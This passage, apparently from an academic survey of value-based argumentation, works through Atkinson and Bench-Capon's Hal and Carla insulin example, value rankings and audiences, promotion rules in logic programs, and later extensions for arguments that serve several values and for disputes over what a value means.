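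Their model records three facts about each person: whether they have insulin, whether they have money and whether they are alive. Anyone with insulin is alive, which leaves six combinations per person and 36 for the pair. At the start both are alive and only Carla has insulin, so the four possible starting states differ only in who has money. There are four joint actions:

- j₀: both do nothing;
- j₁: Hal takes the insulin and Carla does nothing;
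- j₂: Carla buys insulin and Hal does nothing;
- j₃: Hal compensates Carla and she does nothing.

Compensating Carla means buying her insulin, or giving her money if she already has insulin. Hal is assumed here to have no time to buy insulin for himself. A later simulation enforced this restriction with an extra variable.

The values are life and freedom, counted separately for Hal and Carla. L_H and L_C stand for their lives, and F_H and F_C for their freedom. A death demotes life. Freedom is the ability to act, and running out of money reduces it.

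| Starting state | Who has money | If both do nothing | After Hal takes the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | neither | Hal dies (L_H −) | Carla dies (L_C −) |
| q₁ | Carla | Hal dies (L_H −) | Carla buys more (F_C −) or dies (L_C −) |
| q₂ | Hal | Hal dies (L_H −) | Hal compensates her (F_H −) or she dies (L_C −) |
| q₃ | both | Hal dies (L_H −) | Carla buys more (F_C −), Hal compensates her (F_H −) or she dies (L_C −) |

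In q₀, taking the insulin will kill Carla. In the other three states, somebody can prevent her death by giving up money. A fixed label such as "taking the insulin kills Carla" is therefore true in q₀ but need not be true in the others. A sign reversal poses the same problem for a fixed label, though this case isn't quite one, because taking the insulin never promotes Carla's life.

The transition in which Hal takes the insulin has no plus or minus in any of the four states, because both people are alive before and after it and nobody's money changes. In q₀, taking the insulin leads to q₄, where Carla is alive with neither insulin nor money. The minus for her life is on the next transition, from q₄ to q₁₂, when she dies.

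Taking the insulin doesn't get a plus for Hal's life either, since it only keeps him alive. He therefore can't use the positive scheme to argue for taking it, but he can use the negative scheme, because doing nothing demotes his life.

The late minus complicates the objection on Carla's behalf. The formal version of Question 9 requires a minus on the transition Hal proposes, and that transition has none. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write the objection anyway, by looking one step further than the formal version allows. Adding a value such as security, which Carla loses along with her insulin, would put a minus on the first step, but it would no longer set q₀ apart, because she loses her insulin in all four states and all four transitions would get the same minus. Showing the difference requires looking several steps ahead, and later work developed general methods for doing so.

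### The thirteen arguments

Atkinson and Bench-Capon construct thirteen arguments, A1 to A13. Eight of them recommend or oppose an action.

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, to avoid dying. | L_H | none |
| A2 | If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, to avoid her dying. | L_C | A1 |
| A3 | Hal should take it and compensate Carla, so that she stays alive and has money. | L_C, F_C | A2, A5 |
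| A5 | If Hal has money, he should take the insulin and Carla should buy more, so that she stays alive and he keeps his money. | L_C, F_H | A2, A3 |
| A7 | If Carla has money, she should not buy more insulin, to avoid losing the money. | F_C | A5 |
| A11 | If only Carla has money, Hal should not take her insulin, to avoid her having to spend it. | F_C | A1 |
| A12 | Hal should take the insulin and not compensate Carla, to avoid losing his money. | F_H | A3 |
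| A13 | If Hal has no money, he should take the insulin and Carla should buy more, so that she stays alive. | L_C | A2 |

The published list of attacks shows A12 attacking A5, but the table and the calculation that follows the list show it attacking A3, which fits what A12 recommends.

The other five arguments are factual. A4 is the claim that Carla has money, and A6 that she has none. A9 and A10 are the same opposing claims about Hal. A8 is the claim that Hal cannot compensate Carla if he has no money. All five have the value truth, which every audience ranks first. In q₀ and q₁, where Hal cannot pay, A8 therefore defeats A3 even for an audience that ranks Carla's life above every value except truth.

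A4 and A6 are contradictory factual claims with the same value, truth, so the framework alone would leave them tied even when truth is ranked first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon break the tie by considering each starting state separately and having the claim that is true in that state defeat the other.

### What each audience accepts

They also assume that every audience prefers a person's life to that person's freedom, since people have to be alive to use their freedom. An audience may still prefer Hal's freedom to Carla's life, or the other way round.

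In q₀, neither Hal nor Carla can pay for insulin. This eliminates A3, A5 and A13, which all depend on someone buying it, so nothing defeats A2. An audience therefore accepts A1 only if it prefers Hal's life to Carla's. Such an audience has both A1 and A2 in its preferred extension, but A2's attack on A1 fails, so Hal acts on A1.

In q₁, A2 is defeated because Carla has the money to replace the insulin and survive. The remaining objection to A1 is A11, that she will have to spend that money. An audience accepts A1 if it prefers Hal's life to Carla's freedom.

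In q₂, only Hal can pay. The facts rule out every objection to A3 except A12, which fails if the audience prefers Carla's life to Hal's freedom. A3 then defeats A2, leaving A11 as the only objection to A1. If the audience instead prefers Hal's freedom to Carla's life, it rejects A3, and A2 survives. But such an audience also prefers Hal's life to his freedom, so it prefers Hal's life to Carla's, and A2 cannot defeat A1. In both cases, whether the audience accepts A1 depends only on A11.

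In q₃, A2 is again defeated because Carla has money. A3 and A5 attack each other, and acting on either would keep Carla alive, so the audience has to decide whose money should be spent.

| Starting state | An audience accepts "take" (A1) if | An audience accepts "compensate" (A3) if |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | L_H > L_C > F_C | never |
| q₁ | L_H > F_C | never |
| q₂ | L_H > F_C | L_C > F_H |
| q₃ | L_H > F_C | F_C > F_H |

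The condition on A1 in q₂ and q₃ is questionable. It comes from A11, which applies only when Hal has no money, and in those states he has some. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list an attack on A11 by A9, the claim that Hal has money, but their calculation leaves A11 undefeated. If the attack counted, every audience that satisfies their assumption would accept A1 in both states.

The table covers any ranking that satisfies the assumption. Atkinson and Bench-Capon pick out five, which differ in how much weight Hal gives to Carla's interests.

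| Hal's ranking | Order of values | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | (L_H = L_C) > (F_H = F_C) | don't take | take | take and compensate | take; compensation optional |
| Self-interested | L_H > L_C > F_H > F_C | take | take | take and compensate | take; Carla pays |
| Selfish | L_H > F_H > L_C > F_C | take | take | take; don't compensate | take; Carla pays |
| Noble | L_C > L_H > F_C > F_H | don't take | take | take and compensate | take and compensate |
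| Sacrificial | L_C > F_C > L_H > F_H | don't take | don't take | take only if compensating | take only if compensating |

A self-interested Hal and a selfish Hal behave differently only in q₂, where the selfish one keeps his money and lets Carla die. A noble Hal would die in q₀ to save Carla's life. A sacrificial Hal would also die in q₁, where he would only be saving her the cost of more insulin. The noble Hal leaves the insulin in q₀ but takes it in q₁ under the same ranking, because the facts about Carla's money determine which arguments the ranking has to decide between.

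Under the moral ranking, the result in q₀ depends on the choice to have A2 attack A1 but not the reverse. The two lives rank equally, so A2's attack succeeds and Hal should not take the insulin. If A1 also attacked A2, both attacks would succeed, and there would be two preferred extensions, one in which he takes the insulin and one in which he doesn't. A1 doesn't attack A2 because the authors start from Hal's proposal and derive the attacks from critical questions about it, so the attacks run only from the objections to the proposal.

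Elsewhere, the paper says that a legislator who treats citizens equally would be indifferent between the two deaths in q₀. That indifference fits a tie better than a verdict against Hal. Someone could defend the verdict by saying that the insulin belongs to Carla, or that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but no value in the model represents either consideration.

### When Hal does not know whether Carla has money

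Hal knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does, so he cannot distinguish q₀ from q₁, or q₂ from q₃. Atkinson and Bench-Capon hold that a ranking justifies an action only if it supports that action in every state the agent might be in.

If Hal has money, he is in q₂ or q₃. The moral ranking supports taking the insulin in both. It requires compensation in q₂ and allows it in q₃, so Hal can be sure of acting correctly if he compensates Carla. The self-interested ranking supports paying in q₂ but keeping his money in q₃, so it gives him no consistent policy on compensation. Of the five rankings, only the selfish one supports refusing to pay in both.

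If Hal has no money, he is in q₀ or q₁. Under the moral ranking, he should take the insulin in q₁ but not in q₀, so he can't follow the ranking without knowing which state he is in. The noble ranking has the same problem. The self-interested and selfish rankings support taking the insulin in both states, and the sacrificial ranking supports leaving it in both.

Insisting that Hal leave the insulin would mean expecting him to put Carla's money above his own life if he is in q₁. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider this impossibly demanding. They therefore call taking the insulin morally excusable, since he may be in q₁, where taking it would be right, but not morally correct, since he may be in q₀, where the moral ranking rejects it.

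These labels belong to a wider scheme in which an action is obligatory if the moral ranking justifies it. When the moral ranking justifies nothing, an action is excusable if the self-interested ranking justifies it, praiseworthy if the noble ranking does, and supererogatory, or beyond what morality requires, if the sacrificial ranking does. An action that only the selfish ranking justifies may be prudent but is not morally permissible.

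Counting deaths suggests a stronger conclusion, that Hal needs no excuse for taking the insulin. If he takes it, one person dies in q₀ and nobody needs to die in q₁. If he leaves it, he dies in either state. Somebody who values the two lives equally and puts both above money can therefore recommend taking it without knowing the state, because doing so never leads to more deaths and may lead to fewer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reach the weaker verdict because they evaluate each state separately, and in q₀, where one person dies either way, the one-way attack from A2 gives Hal a reason not to take the insulin.

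Their method also ignores how likely each state is. Hal's position is the same whether he thinks that Carla is almost certainly rich or almost certainly poor. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, rework the case with probabilities. Hal's next delivery is two hours away. For each hour he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying, so his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4², or 16 per cent. If he steals the insulin, the probabilities are:

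- 60 per cent that both of them live, because Carla turns out not to need it;
- 15 per cent that only Hal dies, because it isn't enough for him;
- 15 per cent that only Carla dies;
- 10 per cent that both die.

If each death counts as −10, the expected value of stealing is 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Waiting both hours has an expected value of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4, so a utilitarian would steal.

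Kolker and colleagues want to combine several moral theories, so they don't rely on expected value alone. They generate an argument for each possible outcome of each action and ask whether Hal could reasonably be criticised afterwards. If Carla dies after the theft, a critic has to show that another action could have avoided violating a moral theory and that the theft was more likely from the start to violate it. They recommend the action least likely to lead to an outcome open to such criticism. As with the idea of an excusable act, they judge Hal by what he could foresee, but he needs to have probabilities, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version doesn't require.

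The four states also make it hard to write a good law, since one rule has to cover all of them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider four:

- A duty to take the insulin, with nothing about compensation, would let a selfish Hal leave Carla to die in q₂. In q₀ it would favour Hal's life over hers.
- A ban on taking it without compensation would make Hal die needlessly in q₁.
- Permission to take it, with a duty to compensate if possible, would lead to an acceptable outcome in every state. But in q₃ it would favour Carla by making Hal pay when either of them could.
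- A duty both to take it and to compensate if possible would also lead to acceptable outcomes, but would favour Hal in q₀ and Carla in q₃.

None of these laws is both impartial and effective in every state. If people can be trusted not to be selfish, the law can leave the choice to Hal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that a legislature might instead make the political decision to pass the third law, accepting its bias towards Carla in q₃ to protect her from a selfish Hal in q₂.

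They suggest that Hal follow a principle that depends only on what he can know. If he has money, he should take the insulin and compensate Carla. If he has none, he may either take it or not. This also answers Christie. Hal has no duty to compensate Carla when he is penniless, but it doesn't follow that he has none when he has money, because only then can he compensate her.

### Arguments that serve two values

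A3 appeals to Carla's life and Carla's freedom, and A5 appeals to Carla's life and Hal's freedom. The basic framework doesn't allow an argument to have two values, because val gives each argument exactly one and the definition of defeat compares one value with another.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon deal with the problem case by case. They hold that A3 always defeats A2, because A3 has A2's value and another. When A3 meets A5, they disregard Carla's life, which both arguments serve, and compare the two people's freedom. When A12 attacks A3, they compare Hal's freedom with Carla's life, the more important of A3's two values. These judgments are reasonable, but they follow different rules. If the most important value always decided, A3 and A5 would tie in q₃ under both the self-interested and noble rankings, because each argument's most important value would be Carla's life.

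Whether A3 serves a second value also depends on the state. In q₃, compensation lets Carla keep her money. In q₂, she starts with no money and ends up with insulin but still no money, so A3 serves only her life.

Kaci and van der Torre generalised the framework so that an argument can promote several values or none. They replaced val with a function called arg, which takes a value and returns the set of arguments that promote it. In the insulin case, arg(L_C) is {A2, A3, A5, A13} and arg(F_C) is {A3, A7, A11}. Preferring one value to another then means preferring one set of arguments to another, and they distinguish three ways of reading "v is preferred to w":

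- every argument for v ranks above every argument for w;
- at least one argument for v ranks above every argument for w;
- every argument for v ranks above at least one argument for w.

No ordering can satisfy the first reading if an argument promotes both values, because that argument would have to rank above itself. Kaci and van der Torre concentrate on the other two readings. Many orderings may satisfy an audience's preferences, so they select one. Under the second reading, they place each argument as high as the preferences allow, which they call optimistic reasoning. Under the third, they place each as low as the preferences allow, which they call pessimistic reasoning. One argument then defeats another that it attacks unless the attacked argument ranks higher.

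Applying both methods to the noble ranking, L_C > L_H > F_C > F_H, gives these orders for the eight practical arguments:

| Method | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | A2, A13 | A1 | A3, A7, A11 | A5, A12 |
| Pessimistic | A2, A3, A5, A13 | A1 | A7, A11 | A12 |

The optimistic method ranks A3 above A5, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon do. But it also ranks A3 below A2, because A3 promotes Carla's freedom and every argument for her freedom has to rank below A1. Promoting this additional value therefore weakens A3. In q₂, A3 can no longer defeat A2, and A2 defeats A1, so a noble Hal would leave the insulin and die even though he had the money to replace it.

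Under the pessimistic method, A3 defeats A2, so in q₂ he takes the insulin and compensates Carla. In q₃, however, A3 and A5 have the same rank and defeat each other, so the method leaves open who should pay, even though the noble ranking puts Carla's freedom above his.

If arguments can lack values, the optimistic method doesn't need truth as a value. Factual arguments can promote nothing, and the method puts such arguments at the top, so their attacks always succeed. The pessimistic method puts them at the bottom, so it still needs truth as the highest value. Otherwise, in q₀, the fact that Carla has no money would fail to defeat A5, which rests on the wishful assumption that she can buy more insulin.

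## Writing rules for when an action promotes a value

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2007 model gives no reasons for its value labels, so nothing in it connects the plus for opening the window at 27 degrees with the fall in temperature. To correct this, their *States, Goals and Values* (presented at a workshop in 2014 and published in a journal in 2016) replaces δ with rules that derive each label from what is true before and after the transition.

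The missing connection also weakened the arguments. In the formal version of the practical reasoning scheme, the goal can be any proposition that is true in only one of the two states, as long as some value is promoted. Suppose the open window also lets in the smell of cut grass. "The room smells of grass" would qualify as the goal of an argument from comfort, just as "it is 23 degrees" does. Goals were also too specific, because the model could describe a goal only as a fixed set of propositions. Lager, water and juice would all quench the thirst of someone in a bar on a hot day, but the model could not state the one goal that all three drinks achieve.

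### Defined terms and promotion rules

The repair uses logic programs, which are lists of facts and if-then clauses from which a computer can derive further facts. The first program, Θ, defines new terms using the propositions that describe a state. In the example of the two trains and the tunnel, it contains this clause:

crash ← the eastbound train is in the tunnel and the westbound train is in the tunnel

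A term can have several clauses, so a modeller can list every drink that quenches thirst. A term counts as false in any state where the program cannot derive it. A goal can be a defined term, a proposition, the negation of a proposition or a combination of these.

The second program, Δ, contains the promotion rules. Each has this form:

affects(value, current state, next state, sign) if the goal is true (or false) in the current state and true (or false) in the next state

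The sign is + or −. A final clause gives = to every transition to which no other rule applies.

With promotion rules, an agent's values stay the same, and her goals follow from those values and her present circumstances. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue against giving each agent a list of goals instead. Someone may want to visit New Orleans without wanting to live there, so the goal would have to come off her list once she had been there long enough, and go back on if she wanted to return. The list also wouldn't show why she wanted anything on it.

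Atkinson and colleagues describe a third program, which works out the next state from the current one and everyone's actions. Someone who disputes a label can then say whether they object to a definition, a claim about cause and effect, or a promotion rule. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider this essential in law and politics, where people expect reasons for a decision. But their 2021 handbook chapter presents the model with plain labels, so the rules are optional.

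### The four types of goal

A goal can be true or false before a transition and true or false after it, which gives four types.

| Type of goal | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | false | true | "she is in New Orleans" |
| Remedy | true | false | "she is thirsty" |
| Maintenance | true | true | "Hal is alive" |
| Avoidance | false | false | "the trains have crashed" |

Truth values before and after an action are not enough to identify maintenance and avoidance goals. Hal is alive before and after he takes Carla's insulin, but on an ordinary day he is also alive before and after he makes a cup of tea. If a rule promoted life whenever he was alive both times, making tea would promote life too. Atkinson and colleagues therefore describe a maintenance goal as something desirable that would stop being true unless the agent acted, and an avoidance goal as something undesirable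 that would otherwise happen. Applying these descriptions requires comparing two transitions, whereas a promotion rule uses only one.

In the trains example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon avoid the problem by writing a rule for the bad outcome. The transition to a crash demotes safety, which is a reason to choose a different transition, as in Hal's argument for taking the insulin.

### A rule for the window

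The occupant of the room is most comfortable at 21 degrees. If "distance" means the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 21, one rule covers every transition:

Comfort gets + if the distance is smaller after the transition than before it, − if it is larger, and = if it is the same.

In Δ, the rule has one clause for each sign, and the last clause gives =. The rule compares numbers, although the official form allows only true and false. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do the same in their rules about income.

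A rule in the official form could instead use the defined term "comfortable", which is true at 19 and 23 degrees and false at the other temperatures in the model. Comfort then gets + when "comfortable" becomes true and − when it becomes false.

| Transition | Distance before | Distance after | Distance rule | "Comfortable" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 23 | 6 | 2 | + | + |
| 23 to 19 | 2 | 2 | = | = |
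| 19 to 15 | 2 | 6 | − | − |
| 27 to 31 | 6 | 10 | − | = |

Both rules produce all three labels for opening the window, each in the correct case. They differ when the occupant's colleague turns on the heater and the room warms from 27 degrees to 31. Under the "comfortable" rule, this makes no difference to the occupant because she was already too hot. Testing the rules only on the three window openings would not reveal this disagreement.

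The distance rule also saves work. With five temperatures, δ needs a label for each of the 25 ordered pairs of states. If the modeller adds a sixth temperature, δ needs another 11 labels, but the rule doesn't change.

### Two trains and a tunnel

Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat each train as an agent with two values, progress and safety. A train promotes progress whenever it moves to the next stage of its circuit: from away to waiting, from waiting into the tunnel, or from the tunnel to away. A transition demotes safety if "crash" is false before it and true after it.

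When both trains are waiting at the tunnel, each driver has an argument for moving, because moving would promote progress. The objection from critical question 9 is that moving may also demote safety. If both drivers rank safety above progress, the objection defeats the argument and both wait. Since nothing has changed, the same thing happens at the next step, and neither train ever enters the tunnel.

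Atkinson and Bench-Capon then add a definition:

safeToEnter ← the eastbound train is waiting and the westbound train is away

They also change the eastbound driver's promotion rule, so that entering the tunnel promotes progress only if "safeToEnter" was true beforehand. A westbound train that is away can only get as far as waiting in one step, so under this condition the eastbound train can enter without a crash whatever the other driver does. If the westbound train is already waiting, entering now gets = for progress instead of +. The eastbound driver then no longer has an argument for entering, so the safety objection isn't needed to defeat one.

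This change does not end the deadlock by itself, because the westbound driver still has the old rule and still stops for fear of a crash. But if she knows the eastbound driver's new rule, she can answer critical question 17, whether the other driver might move too. He has no argument for entering while she is waiting, so she can go first. Once she has cleared the tunnel, "safeToEnter" becomes true and he can follow. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that a signalling system or a convention about who goes first would also solve the problem.

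The new rule defines progress strangely, though. If the eastbound train entered the tunnel while the other was waiting, it would be just as far along its track as if the other had been away. The rule makes the driver cautious by writing a safety condition into the definition of progress, so his ranking of progress and safety no longer affects whether he enters when it is unsafe. Under the old rule, a driver who ranked progress above safety would have gone in.

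### Another hour at work

An employee works eight hours a day at 10 an hour, and her employer offers her a ninth hour. Her two values are money and leisure. Θ defines income as hours worked multiplied by the hourly rate, so accepting would raise her income from 80 to 90 and cut her free time from 16 hours to 15.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish maximisers, who always want more of a good, from satisficers, who want it only up to a threshold. The promotion rules have the same form for money and for leisure.

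| Label | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| + | the amount rises | the amount rises, and was below the threshold before |
| − | the amount falls | the amount falls, and is below the threshold afterwards |

The table below applies these rules to the ninth hour, for a maximiser of both goods and for satisficers with a money threshold of 80 or 85 and a leisure threshold of 15 or 16.

| Employee | Money | Leisure | Decision |
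|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | + | − | accepts if she ranks money first |
| Satisficer: money 80, leisure 15 | = | = | declines |
| Satisficer: money 80, leisure 16 | = | − | declines |
| Satisficer: money 85, leisure 15 | + | = | accepts |
| Satisficer: money 85, leisure 16 | + | − | declines |

The maximiser has a reason on each side, so her choice depends on her ranking. In the next three rows, the satisficer never has reasons on both sides, and her ranking makes no difference. With thresholds of 80 and 15, she has no reason either way, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that she keeps her present hours.

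The satisficer in the last row has the same labels as the maximiser. The ninth hour would take her above her money threshold and below her leisure threshold, a combination missing from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's table of choices. But they assume that nobody chooses to go below a threshold she has already met to improve another value, even one she ranks higher, so she declines the extra hour. Neither her ranking nor the promotion rules imply this assumption, so it is a separate part of the model.

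An employee can also maximise one good and satisfice on the other. A money maximiser with a leisure threshold of 15 accepts the ninth hour, and a leisure maximiser with a money threshold of 80 declines it, whichever value they rank first.

Under these rules, raising pay may not persuade staff to work overtime. If everyone already meets both thresholds, a rise gives the money satisficers no reason to work more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that it will attract only money maximisers, and not even those if the extra hours would take them below a leisure threshold.

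A pay rise may even reduce the hours people work. At a rate of 10, a leisure maximiser with a money threshold of 80 would demote money by cutting her hours to seven, because she would earn only 70. At a rate of 12, she would earn 84 for seven hours, so she could take the extra free time and still meet her threshold. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that this is why employers often pay a higher rate for overtime alone. The ordinary rate stays at 10, so seven hours still earn her only 70.

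A pay cut can have the opposite effect. At a rate of 9, eight hours bring in 72 and nine bring in 81. The satisficer with thresholds of 80 and 15 now has a reason to work a ninth hour, which they didn't have before the cut. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. In the economist Alfred Marshall's example, when bread becomes more expensive, poor families give up ham and eat more bread because they still need enough calories. All these conclusions follow from assumed rules and thresholds. Atkinson and Bench-Capon did not test them on real employees.

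### Switching an effect off and reversing it

A threshold can remove an effect but cannot reverse it. For a satisficer, an extra hour's pay promotes money when she earns too little and leaves it unaffected when she earns enough, but never demotes it. Likewise, the "safeToEnter" condition can only remove an effect, since entering the tunnel gets + or = for progress, never −.

The distance rule can reverse the sign because the occupant's ideal lies in the middle of the range. Cooling the room brings it closer to 21 degrees from above and takes it further away from below. When a rule uses only true and false, a modeller can get a reversal by defining a term with more than one clause. The drug that thins the blood needs two:

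wrongTreatment ← the patient has a clot and has not had the drug

wrongTreatment ← the patient is bleeding and has had the drug

The promotion rules give life + when "wrongTreatment" changes from true to false, and − when it changes from false to true.

| Patient | wrongTreatment before the drug | wrongTreatment after the drug | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | true | false | + |
| Bleeding | false | true | − |
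| Neither | false | false | = |
| Both | true | true | = |

The facts about the patient determine the sign, so the modeller does not have to write a separate argument for each patient, which the basic framework requires. However, the last row shows a weakness, because a patient with both conditions exchanges one danger for another but gets the same = as a patient for whom the drug does nothing.

The reversal also depends on the modeller thinking of both clauses. If she left out the second, the drug would get = for the bleeding patient, because any transition that no rule covers gets that label. A reader who saw only the label could not tell whether she had judged the drug harmless or had never considered bleeding.

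People can reverse a decision even when no label flips between + and −. The satisficer with thresholds of 85 and 15 accepts a ninth hour, which promotes money and leaves leisure unaffected. If the employer then offers a tenth, her income would rise from 90 to 100 and her free time would fall from 15 hours to 14. Money's label changes from + to =, because she already earns more than 85, and leisure's changes from = to −, so she declines.

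### How large the effect is

Promotion rules explain why an action gets its label, but the only labels are still +, − and =. For a maximiser, an extra hour of work that pays 10 and one that pays 1,000 both promote money, so both are labelled +.

This can affect the conclusion about pay cuts. Suppose the employer cuts the rate from 10 to 8 and offers a ninth hour in the same step, and the employee is a satisficer with thresholds of 80 and 15. Her income falls from 80 to 64 if she works eight hours, or to 72 if she works nine. Both transitions get a minus for money, so she has no reason, based on the labels, to prefer 72 to 64. Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect such an employee to accept the overtime to get closer to her threshold. To reach that result, the modeller has to model the cut as an earlier step, so that the ninth hour raises her income from 64 to 72 and gets a plus.

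Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018), accept that a model sometimes needs numbers. For each joint action, they record the extent to which it promotes or demotes each value, with demotions as negative numbers. Each agent gives each value a weight, and the utility of the joint action is the sum of the extents multiplied by their weights:

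utility = e₁w₁ + e₂w₂ + … + eₙwₙ

For a maximiser offered a ninth hour at the original rate, the extents could be +10 for money and −1 for leisure. If money has a weight of 1 and leisure has a weight of w, the utility of accepting is 10 − w, so she should accept if w is less than 10, that is, if she values an hour of free time at less than an hour's pay. Numerical extents are more informative than a plus and a minus, but she has to say how much each value matters to her, whereas a ranking requires only their order.

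The weights need not come from asking her. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning an agent's value system from its behaviour. It scores how well an action in a given state accords with each value, and adds up the scores over successive steps. In its road trip example, a route's total is the sum of the scores for its stretches of road.

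### When two rules disagree

The same transition can also promote a value under one rule and demote it under another. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, someone is offered a job in Australia that would make her rich and famous, but her partner would stay in Britain. Suppose that under one rule, becoming successful promotes her happiness, and under another, starting to live apart from her partner demotes it. Taking the job meets the conditions of both rules.

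Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest ranking the rules, so that the transition gets its label from the higher-ranked one. This makes it easier to express critical question 8, about a side effect on the same value, because Δ can contain a rule for each effect and the ranking determines which rule prevails. But the ranking is fixed, so the rule about living apart would prevail whether the job lasted six months or twenty years.

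They propose loss aversion as a general principle for setting priorities. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than about making a gain. Under this principle, maintenance and avoidance goals take priority over achievement and remedy goals. Avoiding living apart therefore takes priority over achieving success, so she turns the job down.

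In a stronger version, loss aversion applies across all her values, and her ranking only breaks ties. Even if she ranks money above happiness, she stays in Britain, because moving threatens her happiness while staying only forgoes a gain in money. Her ranking would matter only if both values were under threat.

Under the stronger version, a maximiser would never change her working hours, because an extra hour would reduce her leisure and one hour fewer would reduce her income. Someone working seven hours and someone working ten would both keep their current hours, even if they ranked money and leisure in the same order.

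The same thing happens with the job in Australia. If the woman were already there, rich, famous and apart from her partner, she would have her success to maintain and their separation to remedy. Loss aversion would then be a reason for her to stay, although with the same rules and ranking it was a reason not to go.

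## Handling disagreement about whether a value is promoted

Two people who rank comfort first can still label the same transition differently. Opening the window cools the room from 19 degrees to 15. This demotes comfort for the occupant, whose ideal is 21 degrees, but promotes it for a visitor whose ideal is 16, because the room ends up 1 degree from his ideal instead of 3.

| Room at the start | After opening the window | Occupant (ideal 21) | Visitor (ideal 16) |
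|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 23 | + | + |
| 23 | 19 | = | + |
| 19 | 15 | − | + |

Whether the two disagree depends on the state. At 27 degrees both have a reason to open the window, but at 19 degrees one has a reason to open it and the other has a reason not to.

A modeller can remove this conflict by treating the occupant's comfort and the visitor's comfort as separate values, as Hal's life and Carla's are in the insulin case. At 19 degrees, opening the window demotes one value and promotes the other, and both people can accept both labels. They now disagree only about whose comfort matters more, which a ranking of the two values can represent. But this works only because each person is the authority on their own comfort. If two politicians disagree about whether a tax relief promotes a free housing market, giving each of them a private value called "free market" would hide that they are answering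 the same question differently.

### Mary, Jane and the job in Australia

In the full version of the Australian example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the job offer to two women, Mary and Jane, who would both have to leave a partner in Britain. Both hold the values of money, relationship and happiness, but they have different promotion rules for happiness:

- Jane's happiness gets + if she is successful after the transition, which means rich and famous.
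- Mary's happiness gets − if she has a partner and they live in different countries after the transition, and + if she has a partner and they do not.

| | Money | Relationship | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane accepts the job | + | = | + |
| Mary accepts the job | + | = | − |

Accepting doesn't affect the value of relationship, because both women would still have a partner. Jane expects to cope with living apart, so she accepts. Mary doesn't expect to cope, so she declines if she ranks happiness above money. They can reach these different decisions even if they rank the values the same way and both put relationship first.

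Mary and Jane can challenge each other with critical question 4, whether the goal would really promote the value. In the 2007 model, Mary could only point out that her label was different. With promotion rules, she can offer Jane her own rule and ask whether Jane will really be happy so far from her partner. Jane can ask in return whether giving up success will make Mary unhappy. If each persuades the other, both will accept that success and separation affect happiness. They may still decide differently if they disagree about which rule has priority.

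Atkinson and Bench-Capon put all the candidate rules in one program and let each agent accept some of them. They expect agents will almost always need their own selection, since these judgments are partly subjective. The program records which rules Mary and Jane accept, but not their reasons. If Jane replies that she has lived apart from her partner before and was perfectly happy, she has given a good reason to reject Mary's rule, but the program cannot use it.

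### Arguing about what a value means

People can discuss what a value means as well as how important it is, as Atkinson and Wyner (2013) note in their survey, *The Value of Values*. Mary and Jane may mean different things by happiness. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2010) based their approach in *Practical Reasoning Using Values* on such differences. They objected that earlier work assumed agents already know which transitions promote a value, when people often dispute this because they give it different meanings. They proposed defining a value as a preference order and arguing about where the order comes from.

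They give the technical details in a follow-up paper, *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*. A value becomes a perspective, which is an ordering of outcomes from worse to better in one respect. Some pairs of outcomes may be incomparable. In the room, with < for "is less comfortable than" and ≈ for "is as comfortable as", the two perspectives on comfort are:

- occupant: 15 ≈ 27 < 19 ≈ 23
- visitor: 27 < 23 < 19 < 15

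The valuation function follows from the ordering:

- δ(q₁, q₂, v) is + if q₁ <ᵥ q₂
- δ(q₁, q₂, v) is − if q₂ <ᵥ q₁
- δ(q₁, q₂, v) is = if q₁ ≈ᵥ q₂

If the two states are incomparable, δ has no value for that transition. These definitions produce every label in the window table. The occupant's sign reverses because opening the window at first moves the room up her ordering, then leaves it level, then moves it down. The visitor's ordering rises throughout, so his sign never changes.

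Like a promotion rule, an ordering saves the modeller from labelling every pair of states, but it can't express every promotion rule. Under Mary's rule, an uneventful day at home with her partner promotes happiness, even if the state afterwards is the same as the state before. In an ordering, every state ranks equal to itself, so the derived label would be =.

The orderings themselves come from arguments. Van der Weide and colleagues break an abstract perspective down into more concrete ones until each depends on a single measurable attribute, such as the price of a house or its floor area. They write p ↑ q when outcomes that are better from perspective p tend to be better from q, and p ↓ q when they tend to be worse. This gives a presumptive form of argument:

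ω₁ <ₚ ω₂ and p ↑ q, therefore ω₁ <_q ω₂.

In their example, two people are choosing a house. For Alpha, fun means having friends nearby, so centrality ↑ fun, while for Beta it means being close to nature. If the city centre is further from nature than the suburbs, moving from a suburb to the centre promotes fun for Alpha and demotes it for Beta, and each can explain why.

Beta can attack Alpha's argument by denying that the house is central, denying that centrality makes a house fun, or accepting this in general but claiming an exception, perhaps because the street is too noisy for anyone to enjoy. He can also argue for the opposite conclusion by pointing to something Alpha left out. Jane's reply to Mary would fit here too, as an argument against the claim that living apart negatively influences happiness.

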